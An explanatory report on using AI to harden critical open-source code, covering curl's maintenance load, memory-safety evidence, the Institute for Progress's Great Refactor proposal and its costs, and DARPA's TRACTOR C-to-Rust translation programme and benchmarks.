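# AI-assisted mass hardening of critical software: proposals, precedents, costs and how to tell when it is done

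## Why harden code in bulk, and the three ways to do it

AI-assisted mass hardening means using AI to make large amounts of existing software harder to break into. Most of this software is open source, which means that anyone may read it, copy it and build it into their own products. In the past few years, think tanks, AI companies and government agencies have proposed or begun such work on critical code, meaning software whose failure or compromise would disrupt many systems or an essential service. They want to clear it of vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use to make software do something its owner did not permit. An exploit is the input or program that makes use of such a flaw.

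### How one library ends up everywhere

A company that makes bedside monitors for hospitals, or controllers for electrical substations, writes only part of the software inside them. If a monitor has to fetch updates over a network, the engineers could spend months writing code for that, or they could compile in curl, a free library that already does it. The hospital then buys a monitor whose packaging doesn't list curl.

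Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, depicts all modern software as some custom logic on top of a stack of open components in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). *The pressure*, also by Stenberg, gives the usual estimate of curl's installations as perhaps thirty billion, in phones, televisions, printers, game consoles and kitchen equipment. His list, *car brands running curl*, has 47 entries, and the cars often run fairly old versions.

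Closed products contain open code too. CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned operators of industrial equipment that they may find it difficult to know whether their machines contain a vulnerable module. Industrial equipment is also harder to repair than an office computer. A plant that must not stop has few chances to install an update, and in some industries an updated device is no longer in the state that a regulator certified. Ripple20, a group of flaws that the Israeli firm JSOF disclosed in 2020, shows how widely a single library can spread. The flaws were in a proprietary networking library from the late 1990s, but open libraries get into products the same way. Trend Micro's *Millions of IoT Devices Affected by Ripple20 Vulnerabilities* (2020) lists medical, power, transport, manufacturing and oil and gas equipment among the machines at risk.

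### Who does the repairs

Maintainers decide what changes enter an open-source project, and many of them are volunteers. curl is better off than most projects because Stenberg works on it full time, but its resources are still small for how widely it is used. In *the state of curl*, Stenberg (2026) counts 176,000 lines of code, a core and security team of seven, and $133,506 in project funds. Two people entered about 98% of the past year's changes.

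By May 2026 this team was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025. For each report, somebody has to verify the claim, judge its severity, write a fix, find out when the bug was introduced, and draft a public advisory. Stenberg says assessment alone takes hours to days, but the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a flaw. The work is therefore limited more by skilled attention than by the time it takes to write code.

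AI has added to this load in two ways, first with junk and then with good reports. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. Respondents estimated that about one in four incoming code changes was low quality or AI-generated, and those on large projects named burnout as their top worry. curl was also getting junk security reports in 2025. By April 2026 these had stopped and good reports had replaced them, nearly all made with AI help, and good reports take longer to work through. Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line application cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in labour. The half hour is an assumption, and a security company has reasons to favour a high number, but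 the gap between scanning and review costs fits what maintainers describe.

### A memory error in a few lines of C

Much of the code at the bottom of these stacks is in C or its descendant C++, which largely leave memory management to the programmer. The password check below shows what can go wrong. It simplifies an example from a slide in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* by Wallach, who manages research programmes at DARPA, the US defence research agency.

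```c
char typed[8];            // room for eight bytes
int admitted = 0;         // zero means "no"
strcpy(typed, input);     // copy in whatever the user typed
if (strcmp(typed, "letmein") == 0) admitted = 1;
if (admitted) puts("Come in");
```

The `strcpy` line copies characters until it reaches the end of the input, whatever the size of the destination. The right password fits because its seven letters and an end marker fill the eight bytes. But if a user types nine letters, the ninth is written to the memory just past `typed`. If the compiler has placed `admitted` there, `admitted` no longer holds zero. C treats any number other than zero as "yes", so the program lets in a user who does not know the password.

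In larger programs, an overrun that reaches the address of the next instruction to run can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Reading past the end is dangerous too. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, came from code that accepted a length from the other side of the connection without checking it, so an attacker could ask for more data than was there and receive whatever was next to it in memory.

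Memory safety rules this out. A memory-safe program cannot read or write memory outside what it was allotted, or after giving it back. Rust, a systems programming language about as fast as C, provides memory safety partly through checks when the code is compiled and partly through checks while the program runs. In Rust, the typed password would normally go into a string that grows to fit. If the programmer uses a fixed array of eight bytes instead, the array's length is stored or known in advance, and an attempt to write past the end stops the program. If the compiler can detect the mistake beforehand, as with a request for the ninth item of an eight-item array, the program won't compile.

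Compile-time checks mainly catch another error, use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already given back. *What is memory safety and why does it matter?* compares this to deleting a to-do list, asking for its first item, and getting an item from somebody else's list. Rust assigns each piece of memory one owner, and its compiler rejects code in which a reference could outlive the data it refers to.

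A run-time check prevents a break-in by halting the program, but the stoppage can be serious in itself. Wallach notes that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had an outage in November 2025 because Rust code tried to use a value that was absent and halted. Programmers can also mark parts of a Rust program as `unsafe`, which lifts some of the compiler's guarantees, and they need to do so when they deal directly with hardware or call old C code. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that about 4% of the Rust in Google's phone system is marked `unsafe`. One memory vulnerability had turned up in about five million lines of Rust, and the team caught it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure near 1,000 for Android's C and C++. One case is too few for a reliable rate, and people have had many more years to find the flaws in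 the C code, but the gap is so wide that even a large correction would not close it.

### The 70% estimate

Nearly every argument for replacing C cites the figure that about 70% of serious vulnerabilities are memory errors. The figure has two main sources. Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) reported that memory errors make up about 70% of the flaws to which the company assigns a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) each year. *Memory safety*, from Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser, reported about the same share among 912 bugs of high or critical severity since 2015. Half of those memory errors were use-after-free bugs.

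The result has held up elsewhere. In *What science can tell us about C and C++'s security*, Gaynor collected counts from other companies. For example, memory errors accounted for 173 of the 261 CVEs that Apple fixed in iOS 12, 213 of 298 in macOS Mojave, and 65% of those behind six months of security updates to Ubuntu's Linux kernel. Gaynor concludes that at least 65% of the vulnerabilities in a very large C or C++ codebase will be memory errors. Attackers also seem to favour them. Google estimated in 2024 that memory errors make up 75% of the CVEs used in zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that have no fix yet.

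This evidence comes from codebases of millions of lines, most of them belonging to large companies, and it counts only the flaws that somebody found. *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, goes beyond the data by applying the figure to C and C++ code in general. A library the size of curl is well below Gaynor's range.

The 70% doesn't include flaws that can occur in any language, such as SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a form and the program runs them. Another example is the 2021 vulnerability in Log4j, a logging library maintained by a handful of volunteers. The flaw let attackers into systems around the world, even though Log4j is written in Java, a memory-safe language. The estimate also doesn't cover attacks that need no software flaw, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password.

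The share of vulnerabilities that are memory errors can also change. On Android it fell below 20% in 2025, mainly because Google wrote new code in safe languages while leaving mature C and C++ alone. Google chose this approach because people tended to find memory flaws soon after programmers introduced them, so fewer of the flaws found were in old code. This weakens the case for rewriting twenty-year-old libraries, but it reflects what people could find with the tools of the time.

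### Rewrite, proof, and find-and-fix

IFP names three ways to make software safer that most open-source projects cannot afford: translating code into safer languages, proving that it meets its requirements, and finding and fixing individual flaws. Each removes different problems, and all three require skilled labour, but AI can now do part of each.

A rewrite replaces the code with a version in a memory-safe language, which removes a class of flaws, including those nobody has found. According to Wallach, putting all C and C++ into safe Rust would end buffer overruns, use-after-free and type confusion (treating one kind of data as another). It would also reduce some other errors, such as integer overflow, but would not affect attacks on the processor's timing. Logic errors can also survive a rewrite. Google's Gemini model translated Wallach's password program into clean Rust, but the new version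 still contains the password in plain text, readable by anyone who can open the file. A rewrite can also introduce new mistakes, so developers have to show functional equivalence, meaning that the new program behaves as the old one did on every input that matters. Cost has traditionally been the obstacle. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line, while IFP's plan to rewrite code with AI has a budget of $100 million.

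Formal verification, the proof route, starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. For the password check, the specification might be that the program prints "Come in" only if the input equals the password. Engineers then build a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification for every possible input, and a computer checks each step. The C version above could not be proved correct, because the nine-letter input violates the specification. A finished proof rules out every violation of the specification, whether from a memory error or a logic error, as long as the mathematical model matches the real program and machine. The proof does not cover anything the specification leaves out, such as how long the comparison takes here. `strcmp` may stop at the first wrong letter, so an attacker who can measure the delay precisely enough might still work out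 the password letter by letter.

Find-and-fix keeps the existing code and removes individual flaws. The standard automatic method is fuzzing, which runs a program on very many generated inputs and watches for crashes or other misbehaviour. Fuzzing the password check would soon produce an input that is too long. Differential fuzzing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and flags any difference, so it is also useful for checking rewrites. Fuzzing tests only the behaviour that its inputs trigger. Google's free fuzzing service has found little in curl for years, while AI-assisted researchers put the project on course for thirty CVEs by the middle of 2026. Most findings still need sorting before a maintainer can use them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which thousands of raw AI findings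 were narrowed to 99 checked reports for six projects.

The repair is a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. It protects nobody until the maintainers accept it and publish a new version, manufacturers build that version into their products, and owners install it. For the bedside monitor, at least three organisations must act in turn. An owner who cannot install the patch can fall back on mitigation, which leaves the flaw in place but limits the harm, for instance by cutting the device off from outside networks.

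Publishing a flaw also shows attackers how to exploit it, so finders normally follow coordinated disclosure. They report the flaw privately to the maintainers, and the details come out only after a fix or a deadline, often 90 days. This secrecy is weaker in open source, because the fix may appear in public code before most users have it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such clues into working exploits, which leaves less time to patch.

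### The timing argument

The case for hardening code in bulk, and soon, is that defenders need to find flaws before attackers do. The flaws are already in the code, and AI makes them easier to find for attackers and defenders alike. Attackers who find a flaw first can exploit it until somebody notices, but they lose that chance if defenders find it first and the repair reaches users. Defenders therefore gain by searching and repairing before attackers' tools become cheap and common. They also gain by covering many libraries at once, because an attacker may need only one that was missed. Zemlin (2026), who heads the Linux Foundation, which supports many of the largest open-source projects, makes the defenders' case in *Introducing Project Glasswing*. Zemlin describes the present as the most dangerous period, a transition in which attackers might gain a significant advantage while everyone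 else adjusts.

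## The Great Refactor: a $100 million organisation to rewrite 100 million lines in Rust

In August 2025, Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry proposed a new non-profit that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of open-source C and C++ into Rust before 2030. IFP published their plan, the Great Refactor, in the Launch Sequence, a collection of AI projects that need people to build them. The target is about 570 times the size of curl. The budget is roughly $100 million, or about a dollar a line.

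Bradley and Sastry chose memory errors because a rewrite can remove the whole class of bugs. They estimate that without AI, converting even a moderately sized C codebase would take several person-years from Rust experts, who are scarce and expensive. Adding some Rust to the Linux kernel took thousands of engineer-hours and cost millions of dollars. Large companies pay for such work on their own products, but it is unclear who would pay to rewrite a library that thousands of businesses share. Bradley and Sastry believe that by 2025, AI wrote Rust well enough that human review had become the slow part of a translation.

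### Why a separate organisation

The Great Refactor would be a focused research organisation (FRO), a non-profit set up for a limited time to reach one technical goal. Examples are FutureHouse, which builds AI for scientific research, and the Lean FRO, which develops a language for computer-checked proofs. Bradley and Sastry also considered another DARPA project, a new government team, and a federally funded research centre within a non-profit. They preferred an FRO because its independence would help it recruit, and because it could accept private money and change course as AI improved.

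The FRO would do little research of its own, unlike DARPA's *TRACTOR* programme, which pays for new ways to automate the translation of C into Rust. Its staff would apply the best available models and tools to important libraries and work to get the results into use. *The Great Refactor* advises against spending much on elaborate software to compensate for current models' weaknesses, in the expectation that newer general models will overcome many of them unaided. So far this looks like good advice, since Zemlin dates a big leap in models' coding ability to late autumn 2025, only a few months after the proposal.

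### Choosing, translating and checking a library

The FRO would rank libraries by how many people use them, how well maintained they are, how much they matter for security and how hard they would be to translate. An ideal candidate is a library that supports widely used software, has few people or little money for security, and comes with enough tests to check a translation. Such libraries may be hard to find, because a project short of people is often short of tests too. AI could write the missing tests by recording what the old program does, but this would also record its bugs as correct behaviour.

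IFP suggests starting with parsers (code that turns a file or message into data a program can use), network protocols and system-level utilities. Much of this code handles input from strangers. One of IFP's examples is dnsmasq, which helps devices on a network find addresses. In 2017 it had one main maintainer and came with most versions of Linux and many home routers. That year, researchers disclosed several buffer overflows in it that let attackers run their own code on affected devices. Another 2017 overflow, in Linux's Bluetooth code, let an attacker take over a device wirelessly without pairing with it.

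Older translation tools follow the original C as closely as they can. Bradley and Sastry want AI to improve the structure as well, so that the new library is well documented and pleasant to maintain. But a redesign is harder to check. If every C function has one Rust counterpart, engineers can run both on the same inputs, but after a redesign they may have to compare the whole libraries.

To check its translations, the FRO would build what IFP calls a validation engine, an automated system that tests whether the Rust version behaves as the C version did. It would go beyond the library's own tests and AI-assisted fuzzing, and Rust and security experts would then review the output. "The Great Refactor" lists as a limitation that even extensive tests may not be enough to establish equivalence. Its reason for hope is AI research suggesting that models can judge work better than they produce it,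 which would let a model catch errors in a translation. But even if models are better at judging than at writing, that doesn't show how many errors would still get through. The proposal also calls for checking translations in stages.

The last step is adoption. The FRO would involve maintainers and major users early, write migration guides and tools, and try to persuade the people who assemble Linux distributions to include the Rust versions. "The Great Refactor" also proposes that US government purchasing rules favour memory-safe software, and that adoption rates be one measure of success.

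### The budget and the review load

IFP's budget comes to $98.15 million over five years, and staff account for 71% of it.

| Item | Per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 43 staff, including benefits and taxes | $13.98 million | $69.90 million |
| Grants to open-source maintainers | $2.00 million | $10.00 million |
| Rent, insurance, legal work, travel and other overheads | $1.65 million | $8.25 million |
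| AI services | $1.00 million | $5.00 million |
| Outside security testing and rewards for finding bugs | $1.00 million | $5.00 million |
| Total | $19.63 million | $98.15 million |

The largest group would be 15 Rust engineers, at $200,000 a year each, who would validate translations. The plan also has five AI engineers at $350,000 to $500,000, five security engineers, three formal verification experts, five people to run the computing infrastructure, five to help outside developers adopt the libraries, and five executives and administrators. It includes verification experts because the move to Rust is meant as a step towards proving code correct later.

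The AI budget comes to five cents a line. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens (the fragments of text AI companies charge for), five cents buys 5,000 tokens. A line of code is perhaps ten tokens long, so models could read or write each line hundreds of times. Agents reread a lot of code as they work, but the budget does not look unreasonable.

The number of reviewers is a bigger problem. To review 100 million lines in five years of 250 working days, each of the 15 engineers would have to read about 5,300 lines a day, or 11 a minute for eight hours without a break. If an engineer can properly read 1,000 lines of unfamiliar code a day, which is generous, the 15 would get through less than a fifth of the total. Reading all of it in five years would take 80 engineers and cost $112 million at IFP's rates, more than the entire budget.

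The FRO would therefore have to release most of the code after automated checks alone, with people reading only samples and the parts that matter most. This may be acceptable if the validation engine is very good, but the plan then depends on a tool that the FRO has yet to build, although "The Great Refactor" predicts a need for "surprisingly little fundamental R&D effort".

IFP's proposal is not quite consistent about who should pay. In the summary, IFP asks the US government for $100 million. In the detailed recommendations, it asks for $50–75 million over five years from DARPA, the National Science Foundation or a new interagency programme, with companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon contributing 30–40% of the total. On a $98 million budget, the companies would pay $29–39 million, leaving $59–69 million for the government. The government could tie its money to milestones, such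 as hardening code that its own software depends on. An advisory board with members from the National Security Agency, CISA, the Defense Department and industry would help to set priorities. In return, companies would get early access to the secured libraries, but IFP doesn't explain how that would work for open-source code, which anyone may copy once it is public.

### Rebuilding the $2 billion savings estimate

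IFP estimates that securing 100 million lines would save about $2 billion. The estimate has four stated inputs. An exploited incident costs $4.8 million on average, fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000, attackers exploit about 0.5% of vulnerabilities, and 70% of vulnerabilities are memory errors. For each memory error that a rewrite removes, the expected saving is:

0.5% × $4.8 million + $3,000 = $27,000

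The $2 billion total also depends on how many vulnerabilities the code contains, which IFP does not state. IFP probably assumed one per 1,000 lines, or 100,000 in total. If 70% of those are memory errors, at $27,000 each, the total is $1.89 billion, which rounds up to $2 billion.

The assumption has some support, since Google's historical figure for Android is also about one memory vulnerability per 1,000 lines of C and C++. But that figure counts flaws already found, most of which have presumably been fixed, and a rewrite saves money only on flaws still in the code. curl provides a rough check. At one vulnerability per 1,000 lines, it would still contain 176, and AI-assisted researchers had it on course for thirty CVEs by the middle of 2026. If those thirty were all that remained and curl were typical of other libraries, the rate would be 0.17 per 1,000 lines and the savings would be about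 $320 million. Both conditions are probably false, since researchers may find more in curl and most libraries have had less scrutiny.

The share of flaws that attackers exploit matters just as much. The table shows the savings under different assumptions, with IFP's other inputs unchanged.

| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | 0.1% exploited | 0.5% exploited | 1% exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $55 million | $189 million | $357 million |
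| 0.5 | $273 million | $945 million | $1.79 billion |
| 1 | $546 million | $1.89 billion | $3.57 billion |
| 2 | $1.09 billion | $3.78 billion | $7.14 billion |

Only the top left figure is below the cost of the project. If 0.5% of vulnerabilities are exploited, the FRO would break even at one vulnerability per 19,000 lines. If AI makes exploits easier to write, that share could rise, which would strengthen the case for the project.

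The formula is crude. It credits the rewrite with $3,000 in avoided repairs for every memory error, but a flaw that nobody finds costs nothing to repair. It also counts each exploited flaw as a single incident, although a flaw in a popular library can affect thousands of organisations. IFP's table of past flaws puts the cost of cleaning up after Heartbleed at $500 million or more. Preventing one flaw like that would pay for the project five times over, so the return depends heavily on whether the FRO picks the right libraries.

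Other assumptions make the estimate too high. It assumes that every user switches to the Rust version. It also ignores that attackers will turn to other methods, such as tricking employees, as memory errors become scarcer. The authors expect this shift, and some of those attackers will still get in.

Translation also does not remove quite every memory error. Bae (2026), in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, reports that Microsoft researchers used AI to find memory-safety bugs in Rust's core and standard libraries. In some cases, ordinary safe Rust could trigger undefined behaviour, meaning that the language no longer limits what the program may do. The bugs came from `unsafe` code that relied on unwarranted assumptions. Almost every Rust program uses these libraries, so a flaw in them can affect many programs, though a single repair fixes every program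 rebuilt with the new version. Such bugs change the savings estimate only slightly, but IFP's phrase "eliminating entire classes of vulnerabilities" is too strong.

### Whether old code needs rewriting at all

Google made Android much safer without a mass rewrite. As its programmers switched to memory-safe languages for new code, memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% over six years, and to below 20% in 2025. IFP cites the fall to 24% as evidence that Rust works in real products. The same numbers also support an objection to the Great Refactor, that programmers should write new code in Rust and leave old code alone because most of its flaws have already been fixed.

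A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose that new C code adds 100 memory flaws a year, and that each year people find and fix half of all the flaws present. The total eventually settles at a yearly peak of 200 flaws, of which 100 are fixed each year. Now suppose programmers write all new code in Rust. In the following year people find 50 memory flaws, then 25, then about 12, although nobody has rewritten any old code. A rewrite at that stage would remove few memory errors, and it could reintroduce logic errors that were fixed in the old code long ago.

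The weak point is the assumption that people find half of the remaining flaws every year. Some flaws are much harder to find than others, and people tend to find the easy ones first. A falling count can therefore mean either that the flaws are gone or that current tools cannot find the ones that are left. Android's record includes only the flaws people found, so it does not show which explanation is right.

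In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, relayed a report that the model had identified thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. Zemlin writes that AI discoveries were affecting some of the world's most security-hardened systems. That total isn't broken down by age, and two cases are too few to estimate how many flaws remain per line of old code. But they show that serious flaws can survive decades of use and testing, so the decline on Android is weaker evidence for the safety of old code than it seemed in 2024.

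The objection is also stronger for Android than for the libraries the Great Refactor targets. Google has paid people for years to search its code for vulnerabilities, but few people have searched these libraries. Many of them also change slowly. If a mature parser gains a few hundred lines a year, requiring new code to be in Rust will leave nearly all of the parser in C for decades.

But an AI that finds an old flaw can often help fix it, and a patch is a much smaller change than a new library. The choice between patching and rewriting depends on whether the flaws run out. If stronger models soon find little more in a library, a rewrite adds little to patching. If each new model finds another batch of flaws, a rewrite looks better, because it also deals with the flaws the next model would find. For most libraries, nobody knows yet which is true.

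Google itself now rewrites some old code. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes how its security team used AI to help translate giflib, a C library for GIF images, into Rust. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) notes that the AI translations needed ongoing human oversight. Rewriting selectively fits the evidence better than rewriting everything or nothing. Bradley and Sastry's criteria are also selective, but their target of 100 million lines gives the organisation a reason to choose large, easy codebases over small, dangerous ones.

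### Who would install and maintain the new versions

Bradley and Sastry list slow updating among the plan's limitations, because operators of critical infrastructure often keep outdated software for fear of disturbing a system that works. A Rust library can be harder to install than a patch. The maker of a bedside monitor, for example, may first need a Rust compiler that supports the monitor's processor. Bradley and Sastry suggest incentives for prompt updating but say their proposal does not directly solve the problem.

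The Great Refactor also concedes that many maintainers don't know Rust well enough to take over a translated library. Some C programmers dislike Rust's restrictions on how they handle memory. The paper predicts that this resistance will fade as more projects adopt the language. In the meantime, it proposes contacting maintainers early and offering them migration support and AI tools.

The magazine IEEE Spectrum covered the proposal in January 2026, focusing largely on maintenance. According to alexmorgan's retelling of the report, *Great Refactor Initiative*, Triplett expected AI-translated code to be harder for people to maintain than code translated by hand, and Wallach asked whether the result would look like something a skilled Rust programmer had built from scratch. The retelling also says that AI could translate programs of under 1,000 lines with minimal supervision, but that larger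 ones still needed human management. daily.dev, which summarises technical articles, gives the limit as 5,000 lines with oversight; curl is 35 times that size. These figures describe the tools of January 2026, and models have improved a great deal since.

Bradley was more optimistic and predicted that within five years anyone who wanted a Rust version of a major library could make one. If so, translation will soon be the easy part, and the best reason to have an FRO will be the work that follows. Bradley and Sastry set aside $10 million for maintainers and five staff to help with adoption. One reader, replying to IEEE Spectrum's post about the report, said that without maintainers' interest the project would produce code that nobody used or maintained, and unfairly complained of seeing no plan to engage them.

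This may not be enough. If every library were the size of curl, 100 million lines would mean about 570 libraries. The grants would come to about $17,600 per library over five years, and the five adoption staff would together have about 11 working days for each. IFP intends the grants for only some of the projects, so those would get more and the rest nothing. Many libraries are smaller than curl, which would raise the number of libraries and leave less staff time for each. An FRO also has a limited life, so someone else would have to maintain the Rust versions after it closed.

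### Status in December 2026

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that anyone had funded or founded the organisation. In January, the IEEE Spectrum report still listed the $100 million among the things to secure, and in July IFP's web page still introduced the Launch Sequence projects with "These projects need people to build them."

In a later call for proposals, the Institute for Progress says that "The Great Refactor's author" secured grants to eliminate memory safety vulnerabilities, but it names no funder, amount or organisation. Grants to one author do not amount to an organisation with a staff of 43. In the same list, the institute credits another of its proposals with inspiring a $1 billion programme at the National Science Foundation, so it would probably have mentioned the FRO too if it had been founded and funded.

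Private money may be easier to find than it was in 2025. Institute for Progress' *IFP Update* (2026) reports that more than $25 billion is going into AI for science and into protecting society from AI's risks, from funders such as the OpenAI Foundation. The Great Refactor's budget is about 0.4% of that sum, and the institute offers to introduce authors to funders. But the deadline is now harder to meet. If the FRO opened fully staffed in January 2027, it would have three years before 2030, and each of its 15 engineers would have to accept about 8,900 lines a day.

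## DARPA's TRACTOR programme and how C is translated into Rust

The Great Refactor would need dependable ways to translate C and check the result, and DARPA is already paying for research on both. DARPA (2024) announced the TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) programme in July 2024, citing long-lived defence systems that depend heavily on C. Work began in June 2025 with six teams, whose methods range from mostly machine learning to mostly program analysis. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reports that one team, from the universities of Wisconsin–Madison, California at Berkeley, Edinburgh and Illinois, received $5 million. If the other awards are similar, the six teams cost about $30 million.

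DARPA wants Rust of the quality and style that a skilled Rust developer would produce. Software could already translate C into Rust that compiles, but the output was far from that standard.

### What C's pointers leave out

The best-known older tool, c2rust, translates C by fixed rules. It is fast and predictable, but it keeps C's pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses. *Humanity is stained by the sins of C*, an essay by a programming-languages researcher, illustrates the problem with a function that swaps two numbers. In C, it might look like this:

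```c
void swap(int *x, int *y) {
    int old = *x;     // read the number stored at address x
    *x = *y;
    *y = old;
}
```

Without some clutter, c2rust's version would be:

```rust
pub unsafe extern "C" fn swap(x: *mut i32, y: *mut i32) {
    let old = *x;
    *x = *y;
    *y = old;
}
```

Here `*mut i32` is a raw pointer to a 32-bit integer. Rust's compiler does not check that the address is valid or that the memory is still in use, so the function has to be `unsafe`, and any memory error in the original survives. In *Automatically Translating C to Rust*, Hong and Ryu (2025) criticise automatic translators for relying on such unchecked features. A safe version uses references instead:

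```rust
pub fn swap(x: &mut i32, y: &mut i32) {
    let old = *x;
    *x = *y;
    *y = old;
}
```

An `&mut` reference gives the function temporary, exclusive access to change a number it doesn't own. Before writing `&mut`, a translator has to find out who owns each number, how long the function needs it, and whether `x` and `y` may refer to the same one, because C's `int *` doesn't record any of this. The body of `swap` shows that the caller still owns the numbers, since the function never frees the memory, and that the function needs them only until it returns, since it doesn't store either address. But the body doesn't show whether `x` and `y` overlap. C allows `swap(&n, &n)`, which leaves `n` unchanged, while Rust's compiler rejects the equivalent call.

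The translator therefore has to look at every caller. Suppose a sorting routine calls `swap(&list[i], &list[j])`. A direct translation of that call won't compile even if `i` and `j` always differ, because the compiler treats each reference as borrowing the whole list. The translator could use Rust's built-in method, `list.swap(i, j)`, but that means rewriting part of the sorting routine to make the three-line `swap` function safe.

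In larger programs, the missing information may be further away. Intel, which leads one of the TRACTOR teams, describes a C data structure with a `void *` field, a pointer to data of any type. Only a function elsewhere in the code showed that the field pointed to a hash table. Wang and David, at the University of Bristol, built an earlier translator that infers ownership by analysing the whole program, including nested pointers and data structures that refer to themselves.

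Even safe output can be poor Rust. To add up a linked list, a C programmer writes a loop that follows pointers from one item to the next, while a Rust programmer would normally call the sum method on the list's iterator. The essay argues that Rust prevents memory errors largely because programmers use such abstractions, so a translator has to work out what the loop was for.

### How the teams use language models

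Language models are good at recognising what a loop is for, but their output can be wrong in ways that are hard to spot. The teams differ mainly in how much they leave to the model.

Intel's tool, IDEAS, limits the language model to translating one piece of a C program at a time. Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) explain in *IDEAS for TRACTOR* that conventional software first splits the program into functions, data structures and global variables, then sorts them so that each comes after the ones it depends on. For each piece, the software collects the relevant Rust already written and examples of C code that will use the piece later. The model then translates the piece. If the translation contains `unsafe`, the compiler rejects it and IDEAS tries again.

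IDEAS then generates a wrapper, a thin layer that lets the remaining C code call the new Rust. The wrapper may use `unsafe`, since it has to handle C pointers. If tests are available, IDEAS runs them on the mixed program and retranslates the piece if they fail. It discards the wrappers once everything is in Rust. IDEAS runs extra tests on data structures, because a mistake in one can break every function that uses it. It converts sample data from C to Rust and back, then checks that nothing has changed.

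In Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR*, CRISP rewrites C in small steps, using language models and symbolic tools, which analyse code by rules. The symbolic analysis guides and checks the model's rewrites. CLEAR then compares the original with the translation. Compilers can turn both C and Rust into LLVM code, an intermediate language, and CLEAR uses a formal account of what LLVM code means. CLEAR is designed for concurrent programs, in which several tasks run at once and errors may appear only when the tasks interleave in a certain order.

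*Agentic C to Rust translation* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026) describes ACTOR, a University of Washington system at the other extreme. It gives the whole C project to an ordinary coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs. The translation prompt is 116 to 536 words long. A second prompt tells the agent to write its own tests, run them on the C and Rust versions, and fix any differences.

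Schesch and Ernst found it better to start afresh than to repair c2rust's unsafe output. But *From C to Idiomatic Rust* (2026) reports success in reworking c2rust's output for a network tunnelling program. Developers used AI to replace 168 functions a few at a time, running the tunnel under real traffic after each change. They translated roughly 10,000 lines in 37 developer-hours, or about 278 lines an hour. This method keeps the program working throughout, but a developer has to be involved at every stage, so it may not suit a library that nobody has time to maintain.

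### The benchmark and its scores

MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the teams. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes two batteries of small programs and three larger milestone projects released by September 2026. Battery 01 avoids C's hardest features, such as memory requested while a program runs. Battery 02 adds these features, along with multiple pointers to the same data and a few entries from a contest for deliberately obscure C code. The milestone projects are a library for generating textures (Perlin noise), a digital signature library (SPHINCS+) and a heavily modified version of libgit2, which has around 100,000 lines and implements the version-control system Git.

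The teams see some of the programs six months ahead, while others stay hidden until the evaluation. The laboratory measures correctness, safety, performance and style, in roughly that order of importance. For safety it counts the operations that need `unsafe`, but the count requires interpretation. For example, one team produced a safe function together with an unsafe wrapper that did the whole job without calling the safe one.

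Schesch and Ernst ran ACTOR and several other translators on the benchmark before the libgit2 project was added. The table gives the number of cases passed, leaving out Perlin noise, which is a single case.

| Translator | Battery 01 | Battery 02 | SPHINCS+ | Unsafe code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTOR, using the Kiro agent | 123 of 123 | 73 of 86 | 128 of 128 | 50% |
| ACTOR, using Claude Code | 123 of 123 | 79 of 86 | 116 of 128 | 53% |
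| ACTOR, using Codex | 122 of 123 | 77 of 86 | 44 of 128 | 39% |
| c2rust | 123 of 123 | 80 of 86 | 0 of 128 | 70% |
| GPT-5.4, a single request | 103 of 123 | 51 of 86 | 0 of 128 | 10% |

ACTOR with Kiro passes 325 of 338 cases and c2rust passes 204, but the whole gap comes from one program, SPHINCS+, whose configurations count as 128 separate cases. c2rust fails all of them because two files declare the function `randombytes` in conflicting ways. On the other 210 cases, c2rust passes 204, more than any version of ACTOR. ACTOR's advantages are that it can handle a messy project and that less of its output is unsafe.

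Half of ACTOR's code is still unsafe, mainly because the benchmark requires most translations to be drop-in replacements for C libraries, which must accept C's pointers. On another benchmark without this requirement, only 1% of ACTOR's code was unsafe. This is a dilemma for mass hardening, because a drop-in library is much easier for existing products to adopt but cannot be entirely safe at its boundary with C.

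Intel reports that, on its first attempt, IDEAS fully translated 63 of 80 Battery 02 projects with GPT-5.4 and 73 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Feedback from expert-written tests raised these totals to 70 and 75. The same tests probably supplied both the feedback and the scores. If so, the first-attempt figures are a better guide to how IDEAS would do on tests not used for feedback.

*Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) found that no automated method was best on every measure of quality. Human translations were safer but still had substantial problems with readability and documentation, so people often fall short of the standard of a skilled developer too.

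### When the old code is the only specification

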